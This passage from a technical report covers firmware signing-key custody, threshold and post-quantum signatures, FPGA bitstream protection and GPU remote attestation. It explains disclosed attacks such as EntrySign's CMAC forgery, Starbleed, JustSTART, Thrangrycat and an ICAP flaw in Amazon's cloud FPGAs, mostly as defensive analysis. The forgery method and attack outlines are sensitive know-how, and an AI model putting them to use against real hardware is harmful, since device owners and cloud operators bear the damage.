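A chip with only one fused key hash cannot switch to another key if the private key leaks. Intel's Boot Guard checks a computer's start-up firmware against a key hash fused into the hardware. Matrosov and Pagani count five private Boot Guard keys in a 2022 leak of Lenovo-related firmware code and four more, affecting 116 devices, in the 2023 breach of the computer maker MSI. They found that firmware released in 2025 still used leaked keys, because a maker cannot easily change the hash after setting it.

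Matrosov and Pagani found six different Platform Keys across all of Acer's firmware and 154 across Lenovo's. Acer has fewer keys to guard, but a stolen key would affect more of its devices.

### Requiring several signatures

With threshold signing, the vendor creates *n* keys and the device accepts an image only if at least *m* of them have signed it. (In a variant, several parties hold shares of one key and jointly produce a single signature, so a boot ROM that checks only one signature can still benefit.) Suppose a vendor has three keys and each has an independent 1% chance of theft in a given year. Under a 2-of-3 rule, an attacker needs exactly two keys or all three:

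3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 = 0.000298

That is about 0.03% a year, roughly 1/34 of the risk with a single key. Requiring all three keys would lower the risk to one in a million, but a single failed HSM or forgotten passphrase would stop the vendor from signing anything, including urgent fixes.

The 2-of-3 rule's low failure rate depends mostly on the assumption that keys are stolen independently. Suppose each key still has a 1% chance of theft, but half of that comes from one event that would expose all three, such as an intruder taking over the login system that all the key holders use. The rule then fails about 0.51% of the time, 17 times as often as with independent thefts. The last column of the table assumes that each key also has an independent 1% chance of being lost.

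| Rule | Theft of enough keys, independent risks | Theft of enough keys, half the risk shared | Vendor loses the ability to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.51% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 0.50% | 2.97% |

If the keys share a weakness, even the 3-of-3 rule only halves the risk of relying on one key. The Lapsus$ attacks show how realistic such a weakness is. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, found in its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) that these groups entered well-defended companies by buying valid logins, tricking employees, taking over phone numbers to intercept login codes, and targeting outsourcing firms that had access to those companies. Three key holders in three countries offer little extra protection if the same contractor can reset all their passwords.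 To get close to the 0.03% figure, a vendor would need different administrators, login systems and makes of HSM for each key, and preferably key holders who review the image separately. Without separate review, an intruder can slip a malicious image into the queue that all three sign, without touching the keys.

### Separate roles and a second approver

Vendors can also give different keys different powers. The Update Framework, an open specification for software updates, does this with four roles. According to the framework's *Roles and metadata*, the root role lists the trusted keys for every role and how many of them must sign. The targets role signs the list of files that clients may install. According to the Docs.rs documentation for *tough*, a library that implements the framework, the snapshot role signs a statement of the latest version of all these lists, and the timestamp role stops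 an attacker from replaying an old statement.

The timestamp key signs frequently, so it is usually kept on an internet-connected server, where an intruder is most likely to reach it. An attacker who steals only that key can hide new releases from clients, but would also need the snapshot and targets keys to make them install malicious code. The vendor can keep the root keys offline and use them only to replace other keys. The Update Framework requires support for signature thresholds in every role except minimally trusted ones designed for a single key.

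Uptane adapts the same roles to the many small computers in a car, a problem much like updating the 21 firmware-bearing parts of a DGX server. A GPU's boot ROM can't fetch a recent timestamp because it has no network connection, so the operator's update server or the BMC would have to do these checks. If someone compromised the BMC, the GPU would still rely on its own signature check and version counter.

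All of these keys can still belong to one vendor. Under joint approval, the device also stores a hash of the owner's public key and runs an image only if both vendor and owner have signed it. Someone who steals the vendor's key cannot install anything without the owner's signature, and the owner cannot install code the vendor has not signed. Few operators can inspect NVIDIA's compiled firmware for a hidden function, and the owner gains little if its staff countersign every release automatically. Joint approval also gives a hostile owner another way to block a fix, by refusing to sign it.

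### Public logs of signed images

An owner who cannot read the code can still use a transparency log to check whether everyone else is getting the same image. The log is a public list of released images. The vendor can add entries, but nobody can remove or alter one unnoticed. Google's *Binary Transparency* describes its log for Android software as protecting even against attackers who may have the signing keys.

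The log usually stores a hash of each image in a Merkle tree, in which each pair of hashes is hashed together, then each pair of results, until one root hash remains. To prove that an image is in a log of a million entries, the vendor supplies about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The device combines them with the hash of its image and checks that the result matches the root hash signed by the log's operator.

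In a demonstration by Google, both the flashing tool and the device refuse firmware without such a proof. Google says the proof shows only that the firmware is discoverable, and so cannot be a covert targeted attack, not that it is good. Google's *Firmware Transparency demo design* lists insiders and coerced employees among the threats. The same protection would apply if a government ordered a vendor to sign a special image for one customer, since the device would refuse the image unless the vendor published its hash.

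The log helps only if customers or researchers investigate strange entries. Its operator could also show one version to the victim and another to everyone else, so independent witnesses need to compare and sign the root hashes. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* describes a working log of factory images, though for phones rather than accelerators. For a data-centre GPU, the attestation verifier could require proof that the log includes each reference value, instead of accepting any value that NVIDIA has signed.

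### EntrySign, a flaw in the check itself

Better protection of the signing keys would not have prevented EntrySign, a flaw in how AMD processors verify patches to microcode, the code that determines how a processor carries out its instructions. Google researchers reported it to AMD in September 2024 and disclosed it in February 2025. An AMD processor checks a hash of the public key that comes with a microcode patch, then uses that key to check the signature on a hash of the patch. AMD calculated both hashes with AES-CMAC, which is a message authentication code, not a hash function.

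CMAC processes data in 16-byte blocks. It combines each block *M* with the previous result *C* using XOR (⊕), a bit-by-bit operation that cancels itself when applied twice, and encrypts the outcome with a key *K*:

Cᵢ = E_K(Cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Mᵢ)

Anyone who knows *K* can calculate every intermediate result. To make a forged file match a genuine one, a forger changes the early blocks as they like and then sets block *j* to

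M′ⱼ = Mⱼ ⊕ Cⱼ₋₁ ⊕ C′ⱼ₋₁

where the primes mark the forged file. The forged intermediate result cancels out, the encryption step receives the same input as in the genuine file, and if the remaining blocks are identical, so is the final result. One block of filler is enough. With a true hash function there is no secret that makes this possible.

Every AMD Zen processor needs the same key to check a patch's signature, so extracting it from one chip is enough to forge patches for all the others that use it. In *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, Solar Designer (2025) quotes the researchers' finding that the key from an old Zen 1 chip was the example key in a NIST publication, and that AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4. Solar Designer, who signs messages to the mailing list as Alexander, argued that any other fixed key would have led to the same result, and that the real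 mistake was using CMAC without understanding its properties (Alexander, 2025).

An attacker needs administrator rights on the host, outside any virtual machine, to exploit EntrySign. A malicious cloud operator has those rights, and AMD's confidential computing is meant to protect against such an operator. EntrySign serves here as an analogy for flaws in GPU firmware, but it can also affect GPU customers directly. The H100's confidential computing relies on the processor to protect the virtual machine that sends work to the GPU, so on a vulnerable AMD host the operator could attack that virtual machine without touching the GPU.

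AMD replaced CMAC with a custom secure hash function, and its security processor now installs the new check before the main cores can load a patch. According to AMD, a customer's virtual machine can confirm the fix from the processor's attestation report. Distribution has been slow because each computer maker has to include the full fix in its start-up firmware. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) reported in April 2026, more than a year after disclosure, that machines without the firmware fix cannot verify AMD's new patch format and have to stay on the last compatible microcode, from October 2025.

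A faulty signature check can be hard to repair even when the device can update it, as happened with Supermicro's BMC firmware. Ivanov (2026) recounts how Binarly bypassed the fix for a validation flaw disclosed in January 2025, and then bypassed the next fixes. Neither the original flaw nor the bypasses required a stolen key.

### Post-quantum signatures

The RSA signatures on Hopper's firmware will fail in a similar way if someone builds a large enough quantum computer, because it could calculate NVIDIA's private key from the public one even if the private key is stored in an HSM.

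A chip's boot ROM never changes, so the signature algorithm it uses needs to stay secure for as long as the chip is in use. An attacker can already record encrypted traffic to decrypt later, but a forged signature is a threat only once the attacker can make it. Suppose a maker finishes a design in 2027, sells the chip from 2029, and its last owner switches it off in 2036. If the ROM can check only RSA, the owner can't add another algorithm there, and a quantum computer built in 2034 that can break RSA would leave two years in which anyone with access to it could sign firmware for that chip. An update can change the later checks, but it has to arrive while the old signature can still be trusted.

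The US National Security Agency has therefore given firmware signing one of the earliest deadlines in CNSA 2.0, its list of algorithms for national security systems. Suppliers were to support and prefer the new signatures by 2025 and must use only those by 2030. These rules don't bind commercial data centres, but makers who sell to both markets will probably build one chip for both. In a March presentation, Stern (2026) expected no major revisions to the list during the transition.

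NSA allows ML-DSA-87, a general-purpose signature scheme, and also LMS and XMSS, but only for signing software and firmware. An ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes, compared with 384 for 3,072-bit RSA. LMS signatures are around 1.6 kilobytes at one common setting, and checking one requires only hashing, which suits a small boot ROM. A cautious designer can require each image to have signatures from both an old and a new scheme, so that a forger has to break both.

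LMS makes key custody harder. An LMS key is a tree of one-time keys (32,768 at a height of 15), and the signer must never use one twice, because two signatures from the same one-time key can give an attacker enough information to forge a third. The HSM therefore has to count the keys it has used. If an engineer restores it from an old backup, the count also reverts, and the next release may reuse a one-time key. Vendors that keep spare HSMs need to give each HSM a separate part of the tree.

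## How reconfigurable logic is loaded remotely, and how its protection has been broken

EntrySign let an attacker run forged microcode on an AMD processor but did not change the processor's circuits. A forged bitstream changes the circuits in the programmable part of the chip, known as the fabric, including any that the designer built to check later updates. It cannot change the configuration engine, a block of fixed circuitry that reads the bitstream and sets up the fabric. The engine does much the same job as a GPU's boot ROM, and nobody can correct its faults after manufacture.

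### From file to circuit

FPGA makers only partly document their configuration engines. In *JustSTART*, Ender, Hahn and colleagues (2024) studied the engine in Xilinx (now AMD) UltraScale and UltraScale+ FPGAs by sending it up to two million altered bitstreams a day and reading its registers afterwards. A bitstream can reach this engine through five interfaces. SPI and BPI load it from a flash chip, SelectMAP lets another chip such as a microcontroller send it, and JTAG is a port for testing and debugging. The Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP) is inside the fabric, so a running design can use it to reconfigure the chip.

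The engine ignores its input until a fixed 32-bit pattern arrives. The rest of the bitstream is a series of packets that each write to or read from one of the engine's registers. Most of the data goes to a single register that feeds the fabric, while writes to other registers act as commands that set options, verify the checksum or start the design. Xilinx documents 20 registers, but the addresses have room for 32, and writing certain values to one of the undocumented registers froze the chip until someone cut its power.

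Encryption keeps an attacker from copying the design as it loads, and authentication keeps the chip from running an altered one. Xilinx's 7-Series FPGAs use AES-256 for encryption and HMAC, a message authentication code built from a hash function, for authentication. An FPGA has no spare memory to hold a whole bitstream while checking it, so the decryption engine decrypts the bitstream as it arrives and loads it into the fabric. The engine can check the HMAC only when it reaches the end of the bitstream. If the HMAC is wrong, the engine resets the chip instead of starting the design.

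UltraScale chips can protect a configuration file in three ways: AES encryption with built-in authentication, an RSA signature on an unencrypted file, or an RSA signature on an encrypted one. The AES key is stored in eFuses or in a small memory with its own battery, and eFuses also hold a hash of the RSA public key. Two more fuses make the chip refuse any file that lacks encryption or a signature. Owners have to burn these fuses as well as install the keys, because a chip that only has a key can still load an unprotected file.

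The engine normally lets engineers read a design back through the external ports for debugging, but it blocks this after loading an encrypted design.

### Changing part of a running chip

With partial reconfiguration, the engine rewrites part of the fabric while the rest keeps working. On UltraScale+ chips, the smallest piece it can rewrite is a frame of 93 32-bit words (2,976 bits). A cloud provider's shell uses the ICAP to load each customer's design into the region set aside for it, and the shell's PCIe connection to the host stays up throughout.

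The largest FPGAs consist of several dies in one package, each with its own engine and ICAP. *Silicon Heist*, by Klix, Hahn and colleagues, describes the three-die chips in Amazon's F1 and F2 servers. The engine on the primary die can configure the other two dies, but neither of those can configure the primary. Amazon's shell occupies the ICAPs on the primary die and one other, leaving the third in the customer's region. AMD's documentation said that a design loaded by partial reconfiguration could not use an ICAP.

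### The 2009 remote-update protocol

If an FPGA is a peripheral in a server, software on the host can manage its updates with ordinary cryptography. *Security for volatile FPGAs* (Drimer, 2009) considers the harder case where no trustworthy processor is available, and describes a protocol that Drimer developed with Markus Kuhn. The design running on the FPGA includes a circuit, called the update logic, that receives the next bitstream, checks it and writes it to flash. After a reset, the configuration engine loads the new bitstream from flash. The engine needs no new features, so the protocol works on existing chips.

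The server and the update logic share a secret key, *K*, which is different for every FPGA and is part of the bitstream. The FPGA has a public identity number and a counter, *N*, which is kept in flash and can only increase. Every message except the data blocks carries a message authentication code calculated with *K*.

| Sender | Message | Contents | What the FPGA does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | GetStatus | The identity and version it expects, an upper limit for *N*, and a nonce | Checks the code, identity, version and limit; if all pass, adds 1 to *N* |
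| FPGA | RespondStatus | Its actual identity and version, *N*, and the version now in flash | Goes no further if any check failed |
| Server | Update | The command alone | Records that the flash holds no valid design, then erases it |
| Server | Data | The new bitstream in *L* blocks | Writes every block except the last |
| Server | UpdateFinal | The new version number | Checks the code for the whole session; if it matches, writes the last block |
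| FPGA | UpdateConfirm or UpdateFail | The result | Waits for a new session |
| Server | GetStatus again, then Reset | A new nonce, then the command | Sends ResetConfirm and reloads from flash |

Each code also covers the code before it. If T₀ is the code on the Update command and Bᵢ is block *i* of the bitstream, both sides calculate

Tᵢ = MAC_K(Bᵢ, Tᵢ₋₁)

and the code on UpdateFinal is MAC_K(UpdateFinal, new version, T_L). Changing one bit of block 5 changes T₅ and every value after it, so the final check fails. The same happens if an attacker drops a block, swaps two blocks or splices in part of another session.

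If an attacker records a session in which *N* rose from 7 to 8 under a limit of 8, and replays it when *N* has reached 12, the FPGA stops processing the old GetStatus message. The message has a valid code, but 12 is not below the message's limit of 8. The limit also stops the attacker from repeating a genuine message to drive the counter up or wear out the flash, which typically lasts 100,000 to a million writes.

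Drimer recommends 64 random bits for the server's nonce. Someone who queried an FPGA a thousand times a second for ten years would collect replies for less than one ten-millionth of the possible nonces.

The FPGA withholds the last block because the configuration engine won't start a design whose final part, with the checksum, is missing. A forged update therefore leaves an incomplete file that cannot run. But the old file is gone, so if the power fails before the server completes another update, the device has nothing to load. Drimer recommends this single-slot arrangement only where power and communications are reliable.

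A second slot solves this, as on AMD's MA35D card, and a third can hold a fallback that nobody overwrites. The engine then has to skip a damaged file and find the next one, but it may fail to. In Drimer's experiment, a Xilinx Virtex-5 did not load a complete bitstream stored after an incomplete one, probably because the engine could not recover from the abrupt end of the first file.

The protocol also works for devices that are usually offline. The server computes all its messages in advance and puts them on a small token, which a technician plugs into the device. The token needs no secret key, so someone who steals it cannot create new updates.

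The shared key *K* is a weak point. If the flash holds the bitstream unencrypted, anyone who reads the flash can extract *K* and forge updates for that FPGA. The server needs every device's key, or a master key to derive them, so an intruder who copies the server's keys can forge updates for the whole fleet. With digital signatures, the devices would hold only a public key. CMAC, which AMD misused in its microcode check, is safe in this protocol as long as *K* stays secret.

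### Stopping old bitstreams from coming back

These messages prevent replay over the network, but not by an attacker who can rewrite the flash directly. That attacker can restore an old bitstream and its matching counter, and the engine will load the bitstream because it is genuine. The security versions and eFuse counters described earlier would prevent this only on chips whose engines check them, and the protocol was designed for engines that can't.

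Drimer suggests either sealing the FPGA and its flash in a tamper-resistant enclosure or providing service only if the device regularly proves that it is running the current version. The second approach suits a device that is useless without its server, such as a television set-top box, but an accelerator that can work offline would keep running the old design.

*Secure Protocol Implementation for Remote Bitstream Update Preventing Replay Attacks on FPGA* (2010) addressed the same problem for mass-market products and spacecraft, which are too expensive to retrieve for an update. Researchers at that time considered two main approaches. In the first, a trusted microprocessor sends the FPGA a new nonce every ten seconds, and the FPGA replies with an encrypted message that includes its version. This works on any FPGA but detects an old bitstream only after it has started running. In the second,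 the FPGA stores the current version's tag in a 128-bit non-volatile register and rejects any bitstream whose tag does not match. This prevents the old design from starting, but the chip maker must build in the register and the comparison.

Later designs used partial reconfiguration to keep the update logic running. In *Secure, remote, dynamic reconfiguration of FPGAs* (2014), a static partition handles the secure protocol with the server, and a single reconfigurable partition holds the design that changes. The static partition stays in place during an update, so it can presumably try again if the new design fails. An attacker who replaces the static partition still controls everything loaded after it. Drimer calls this the initial configuration problem. If the first bitstream is not trustworthy, nothing it loads or checks can be trusted.

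### Updates on a commercial card

Commercial FPGAs have long supported remote updates, with a focus mainly on making the updates reliable. Altera's *Arria GX Device Handbook, Volume 2* (2008) distinguishes application images, which do the useful work, from a factory image that serves as the fallback and manages updates. Drimer pointed out that neither Altera nor Xilinx had considered security in their published update methods.

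Intel bought Altera and added signature checks to its accelerator cards under the name Secure Remote System Update. Intel's *Board Management Controller User Guide* (2020) describes the process for the N3000-N, a card with an Arria 10 FPGA and a smaller FPGA, a MAX 10, that serves as its BMC:

1. The host sends the new image over PCIe to the Arria 10.
2. The Arria 10 passes it to the MAX 10, which puts it in a temporary part of the flash called the staging area.
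3. Firmware on a small processor inside the MAX 10 calculates the image's SHA-256 hash and checks its signature, using a 256-bit elliptic-curve key.
4. If the signature is valid, the firmware copies the image to the flash area from which the card normally loads its design. Otherwise it reports an error and leaves that area alone.

The image travels through the FPGA it will reconfigure, so a hostile design already running there could corrupt the update or stop it. That design could not get its own image accepted, because the MAX 10 does the checking. To avoid the time-of-check flaw described earlier, the MAX 10 must also block writes to the staging area between the check and the copy.

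The same process updates the MAX 10's own firmware and logic. Intel can therefore fix a bug in the checking code without recalling the card, which would be impossible if that code were in a boot ROM, but someone who steals the signing key can also replace the checking code.

### An FPGA that holds its own signing key

An owner can reduce the damage from a stolen vendor key by arranging for nobody to have the key outside the device. In Coughlin, Cusack and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking the Trust Dependence on Third Party Processes for Reconfigurable Secure Hardware*, the assumption is that a manufacturer is honest on the day it sets up a device but that hackers, or a court, may get hold of its keys later. The device goes through four steps once, in a trusted facility:

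1. It generates a key pair for its own secure boot.
2. It signs its first configuration with the private key.
3. It puts the private key in storage that only the device can read.
4. It programs the public key into its secure boot hardware.

From then on, the device runs only configurations that it has signed itself. Each configuration includes a policy for replacing it. The policy might require the developer's signature, the user's PIN, or both, or it might forbid updates. When an update arrives, the running design checks it against the policy, signs it with the private key and writes it over the old configuration. If the policy requires both, a thief with the developer's key would still need the user's PIN. This is a form of the joint approval discussed earlier, except that the owner holds a PIN instead of a signing key.

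Coughlin and colleagues built this on a Xilinx Zynq UltraScale+, which combines an FPGA with an ARM processor. The FPGA could not reach the SD card that held the boot image, and only Xilinx's own tools could produce an image in the right format. So although the FPGA checked the update, the device then restarted into a small operating system on the ARM processor, which received the private key and did the signing. The key is more exposed during those minutes than the design intends.

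Errors in the policy matter more here than in an ordinary update system. If a policy wrongly rejects every update, the manufacturer doesn't have the key and so cannot override it. If the policy doesn't compare version numbers, it will accept an old update with a valid signature. In the prototype, the key that encrypts the private key is in battery-backed memory, so if the battery died, the device would probably still run but could never be updated.

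### Encrypted designs and provider inspection

In the schemes above, the same company often owns both the hardware and the design. When a customer rents an FPGA, the cloud provider owns the hardware and the customer owns the design. The customer may have spent years on an accelerator design and would like to upload it encrypted so that the provider can't copy it. But the provider needs to read it, because some circuits draw enough current to crash the server or wear out the chip.

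Cloud providers keep control over what customers load. According to Klix and colleagues, an Amazon customer uploads a nearly finished design rather than a bitstream. Amazon's servers check the design for forbidden elements and for loops of logic that switch rapidly and waste power, then generate the bitstream. Only Amazon's own software can load it, and monitors slow or stop the customer's circuits if they use too much power or get too hot.

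*Trusted Configuration in Cloud FPGAs* (Zeitouni, Vliegen and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to give the cloud provider the results of design checks while keeping the customer's design confidential. The checks run on a machine with Intel SGX, a processor feature that isolates a program from the rest of the computer, including its operating system. The system also uses a small trusted shell on the FPGA, which took up less than 1% of the FPGA on a Xilinx VCU118 board.

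An overhead of 1% is too small for logic space to be the main obstacle to adoption. However, the customer and provider must both trust the trusted shell and Intel's SGX isolation, which researchers have broken several times. The provider must also accept a fixed list of checks, because its engineers can't inspect a suspicious design.

Amazon could see every design, but its checks had a serious gap. Klix and colleagues found that an ordinary customer could include the third die's ICAP in a design, because AMD enforced its rule against this only in software. Through the ICAP, the customer could change parts of the chip without Amazon's inspection and eventually reach the internal debugging port that programs the eFuses.

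An attacker with that access could burn their own keys into the third die, force it to accept only files signed and encrypted with those keys, and demand a ransom. Amazon would permanently lose the use of about a third of each affected FPGA. Earlier researchers counted 300 distinct FPGAs in Amazon's F1 service, and Klix and colleagues put the retail price at about $40,000 each, so replacing those 300 alone would cost roughly $12 million. Amazon limits how many servers a customer can rent at once, which would slow an attacker.

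The researchers tested the fuse-burning only on their own boards, but Amazon confirmed that it would have worked in its cloud. The researchers told Amazon and AMD in April 2025. Amazon now rejects designs that contain the ICAP, which was a straightforward repair because the fault was in its own checks. AMD has published an advisory covering 19 FPGA models. A provider could also burn the fuses that lock the security settings before renting out a chip, but it could then no longer change those settings itself.

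Inspection can also cover the finished bitstream. In *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration*, Stahle-Smith, Antley and colleagues (2026) trained a system to flag suspicious bitstreams without the source code or the maker's tools. On 1,383 bitstreams it reached a macro F1 score of 0.91, where 1 would mean no missed threats and no false alarms. It seems useful as an extra check but too inaccurate to rely on alone, particularly against an attacker who can test designs on a copy of the detector. The screening has to run after decryption because an encrypted file looks like random data.

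A proposal from October 2026 leans the other way, towards the customer. Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Aggregate Encryption with Identity-Based Authentication for Multi-Vendor FPGA Cloud Deployment*, want a design company to be able to send one design to FPGAs from several makers without giving the cloud provider any key. Their system, SAEID, works like this:

1. Each FPGA maker gives its devices individual decryption keys, along with identity keys that it derives from their names, so that the devices need no certificates.
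2. The design company chooses devices that can run its design and encrypts the bitstream for them with a new AES key.
3. It encrypts that AES key once for each maker's group of devices. The encrypted key stays the same size however many devices are in the group.
4. Each authorised device proves its identity, recovers the AES key on its own and checks that the bitstream is meant for it.

The provider stores and forwards these messages but cannot decrypt them. A device removed from the group cannot read later designs, and a new device cannot read earlier ones. Proving a device's identity takes about 4.35 milliseconds, and adding a device to a group takes about 5 microseconds. Decrypting entirely in software on a ZC702 board, which has a small ARM processor, took 191 milliseconds. This delay matters little because an FPGA changes designs infrequently.

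SAEID doesn't resolve the conflict over inspection, since a provider that cannot decrypt a design cannot check it. The provider would have to add something like the SGX checks or accept the risk. SAEID also gives FPGA makers more power, because each keeps a master secret from which it can derive its devices' identity keys. Debnath and colleagues assume that the makers protect these secrets. Their scheme also cannot yet withdraw a design company's credentials without setting up the maker's identity system again.

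### Starbleed

Schemes that load an encrypted bitstream depend on the FPGA's configuration engine to protect the bitstream, and the engine in Xilinx's very common 7-Series does not. Ender, Moradi and Paar (2020), in *The Unpatchable Silicon*, broke both its encryption and its authentication with an attack known as Starbleed. The attack makes the chip decrypt the bitstream, so the attacker does not need to find the AES key.

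The flaw is that the engine acts on data before authenticating it. The 7-Series encrypts bitstreams in CBC mode, which lets someone without the key alter the encrypted file and cause predictable changes in the decrypted text. The HMAC at the end of the file is meant to catch such changes, but the engine carries out the altered commands before it reaches the HMAC. These commands can leave pieces of the decrypted design where an outsider can read them, even though the chip resets after the failed check.

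Authentication also failed because the HMAC key is inside the encrypted file. An attacker who can decrypt the file and create new encrypted content can choose a key and calculate a matching authentication code. Reading the complete bitstream of a mid-sized Kintex-7 took 3 hours and 42 minutes and did not require expensive equipment.

Ruhr University Bochum (2020) listed the affected chips as the 7-Series (the Spartan, Artix, Kintex and Virtex families) and the older Virtex-6. The attack recovers 30 of every 32 bits on these chips. The 7-Series made up about 35% of Xilinx's revenue in 2018. Xilinx confirmed the flaw a day after the researchers reported it in September 2019, and agreed that only new silicon could fix it. The UltraScale chips were not vulnerable to this attack. They check the configuration file in blocks of eight words, which presumably makes it harder to insert an altered command.

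Xilinx disputed the attack's importance, telling SecurityWeek that the only proven way to carry it out needed close physical access, and that an adversary with such access posed many other threats. The researchers replied that the attack needs only a configuration interface. On boards where a network-connected microcontroller loads the FPGA, anyone who takes over the microcontroller has one. Each position holds for some boards, so an operator with 7-Series parts needs to check what is wired to the SelectMAP and JTAG ports. A BMC that can reach them could give an attacker a remote route.

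Before Starbleed, researchers had already broken the protection of these chips in the laboratory. They recovered keys in 2011 by measuring power use, and in 2017 they read decrypted data from a Kintex-7 by shining infrared light through the back of the chip. Starbleed made breaking the protection cheap, and gave designers a reason to skip the built-in decryption and decrypt in the fabric, where they can choose a better method. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* warns that someone with similar optical equipment can still read the decrypted data as it passes through the ICAP of a 7-Series chip.

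### JustSTART

Ender and other researchers later looked for similar flaws with ConFuzz, an automated tool that generates altered bitstreams and checks for unexpected results. It rediscovered Starbleed. The researchers also used it to look for a way past the RSA signature check on UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips, by having it report any case in which the chip started a design without a valid signature. It found one, which they called JustSTART.

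This flaw lets attackers bypass authentication without the private key. The RSA arithmetic is sound, but attackers can make the engine start a design that never passed the check. According to AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024), the attack works on chips that use RSA authentication without enforcing encryption. Attackers can then load any design. AMD told SecurityWeek that the flaw does not expose encrypted bitstreams or AES keys.

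AMD can't patch the engine, but owners can protect a chip by burning the fuse that forces it to accept only encrypted files. According to AMD, an owner who doesn't need to keep the design secret needn't take special care to protect the AES key, presumably because the flaw affects only unencrypted files. The fuse is permanent, though, so an owner who loses the key can never load another design.

Some careful owners were probably exposed because they had good reasons to sign bitstreams without encrypting them. Signing alone makes sense for an open-source design, and a US Department of Defense guide from December 2022 recommended authentication alone against an adversary who swaps the bitstream. It also seemed a reasonable basis for replacing a weak decryption engine, since a signed first-stage bitstream could contain a new one. JustSTART undermines that plan on any chip where the fuse has not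 been burned.

A signature on the file blocks Starbleed and compulsory encryption blocks JustSTART, so Klix and colleagues advise owners of UltraScale+ chips to enforce both with fuses, even if they need only one. Fuses don't fix another weakness in a few of these chips, whose packages contain several dies. AMD's *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices* reports that someone who takes apart such a package can read the unencrypted configuration from the connections between the dies.

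### Thrangrycat

An FPGA can be a device's root of trust, the part that checks everything else. Cisco built the root of trust in many of its routers, called the Trust Anchor, around an FPGA that monitors start-up and resets the router if the first code to run is not genuine. In 2019 Kataria and colleagues published Thrangrycat (also spelled Thangrycat), an attack on the Trust Anchor.

The FPGA that served as the root of trust loaded its bitstream from an external flash chip without any cryptographic check, and an attacker with administrator rights on the router could rewrite that flash. The researchers altered the bitstream so that the FPGA no longer enforced its checks. Malicious start-up code could then run, survive reboots and block later updates to the Trust Anchor. Unlike the two Xilinx attacks, this one did not involve breaking encryption, because the bitstream was not encrypted. The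 attack could also be carried out remotely by combining it with a second flaw that gave remote administrator access.

The flaw affected more than a hundred Cisco products. Cisco could repair many of them because the fix meant changing a bitstream and the code that guards it, not a fixed hardware engine. But Cisco warned that in most cases the repair required reprogramming the FPGA on site, and that a failure partway through could leave the router unusable until someone replaced the hardware.

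## How an accelerator proves what firmware it is running

The owner of a router altered through the Thrangrycat vulnerability could learn little from its start-up checks, because the attacker had changed the FPGA that performed them. In remote attestation, another computer checks the device's signed measurements, but this works only if altered firmware cannot use the signing key. Most of the design work goes into protecting that key.

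### Who does what

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published a common vocabulary for attestation in January 2023 as RFC 9334. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define each role by what it produces and receives:

- The attester is the device. It produces evidence, meaning signed claims about its own state.
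- The verifier compares the evidence with reference values and a set of rules, then issues a result.
- The relying party uses the result to decide something, such as whether to send the device a decryption key.
- The endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign, most often by issuing a certificate for its key.
- The reference value provider, usually the manufacturer again, supplies the measurements that approved firmware should produce.

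One example is a manufacturer that sells devices containing a machine-learning model and wants to keep the model secret, possibly even from buyers. Its server releases the model's decryption key only to a device that passes attestation. Buyers have physical access to the hardware, so this protection lasts only until someone extracts a device's signing key.

One company can hold several roles. When a customer rents an H100, the customer is the relying party and NVIDIA is both endorser and reference value provider. The customer can run the verifier in its own protected virtual machine or use NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, in which case NVIDIA is also the verifier. For its network cards and switches, NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* also names NVIDIA as endorser and reference value provider, and encourages customers to build their own verifiers.

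A result can reach the relying party in two ways. In the passport model, the device sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and can show it to any number of relying parties. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier, which returns the result. Reusing a passport saves work, but the result can become outdated. If the verifier issues a passport on Monday and the operator installs older firmware on Tuesday, a relying party that accepts the passport on Wednesday is relying on a description of the device as it was on Monday.

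An endorsement also doesn't establish whose device it is. A stranger's genuine GPU has the same kind of certificate as the GPU a customer is paying for. Birkholz and colleagues make this point about company laptops, where an employer wants to admit only machines it owns, not every healthy machine from the same maker. A relying party that needs to distinguish them needs its own list of device identities.

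### One challenge, one answer

Before anything else, the verifier needs the public half of the device's attestation key, AK, and a reason to believe the key belongs to a real device. Normally a certificate chain provides both. The exchange then has three steps:

1. The verifier picks a random nonce N and sends it to the device.
2. The device returns its measurements M and a signature σ = Sign(AK, N ‖ M), where ‖ joins two strings end to end.
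3. The verifier accepts the answer only if σ is valid for N ‖ M, N is the nonce it has just sent, and M agrees with the reference values.

If an operator changes M in transit, the signature check fails. If the operator replays an earlier response, the nonce is wrong. If the device loaded unapproved firmware, the signature and nonce are valid, but M does not match the approved value.

The operator can still forward the nonce to a clean GPU of the same model elsewhere and return that GPU's answer. All three checks pass, because a genuine, up-to-date device signed the fresh nonce. The verifier therefore has to check which device answered and tie the answer to the connection that will carry its data. Linking a GPU's evidence to its host server is harder still. Intel describes an arrangement with two independent verifiers, one for the host and one for the GPU.

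The nonce shows that the device signed the report after the verifier chose N, but the measurements inside can be much older. Suppose a GPU records its hashes when it boots on 1 March. On 10 March an attacker exploits a bug in the running firmware without changing the stored image. A report signed on 20 March would contain a fresh nonce and the correct hashes from 1 March, so it would not reveal the attack. Birkholz and colleagues make the signer responsible for ensuring that old values are still accurate when it signs them, which is difficult for a device that measures only at boot.

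A verifier can also limit a report's age without nonces. A device with a trustworthy clock can sign the time, although many protected environments have no such clock. Or a distributor can send the same short-lived identifier to all devices and verifiers, and each device includes the latest one in its evidence. With ten thousand GPUs, the verifier then doesn't have to track ten thousand nonces, but it has to accept evidence as old as the identifier's lifetime.

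### Asking for measurements with SPDM

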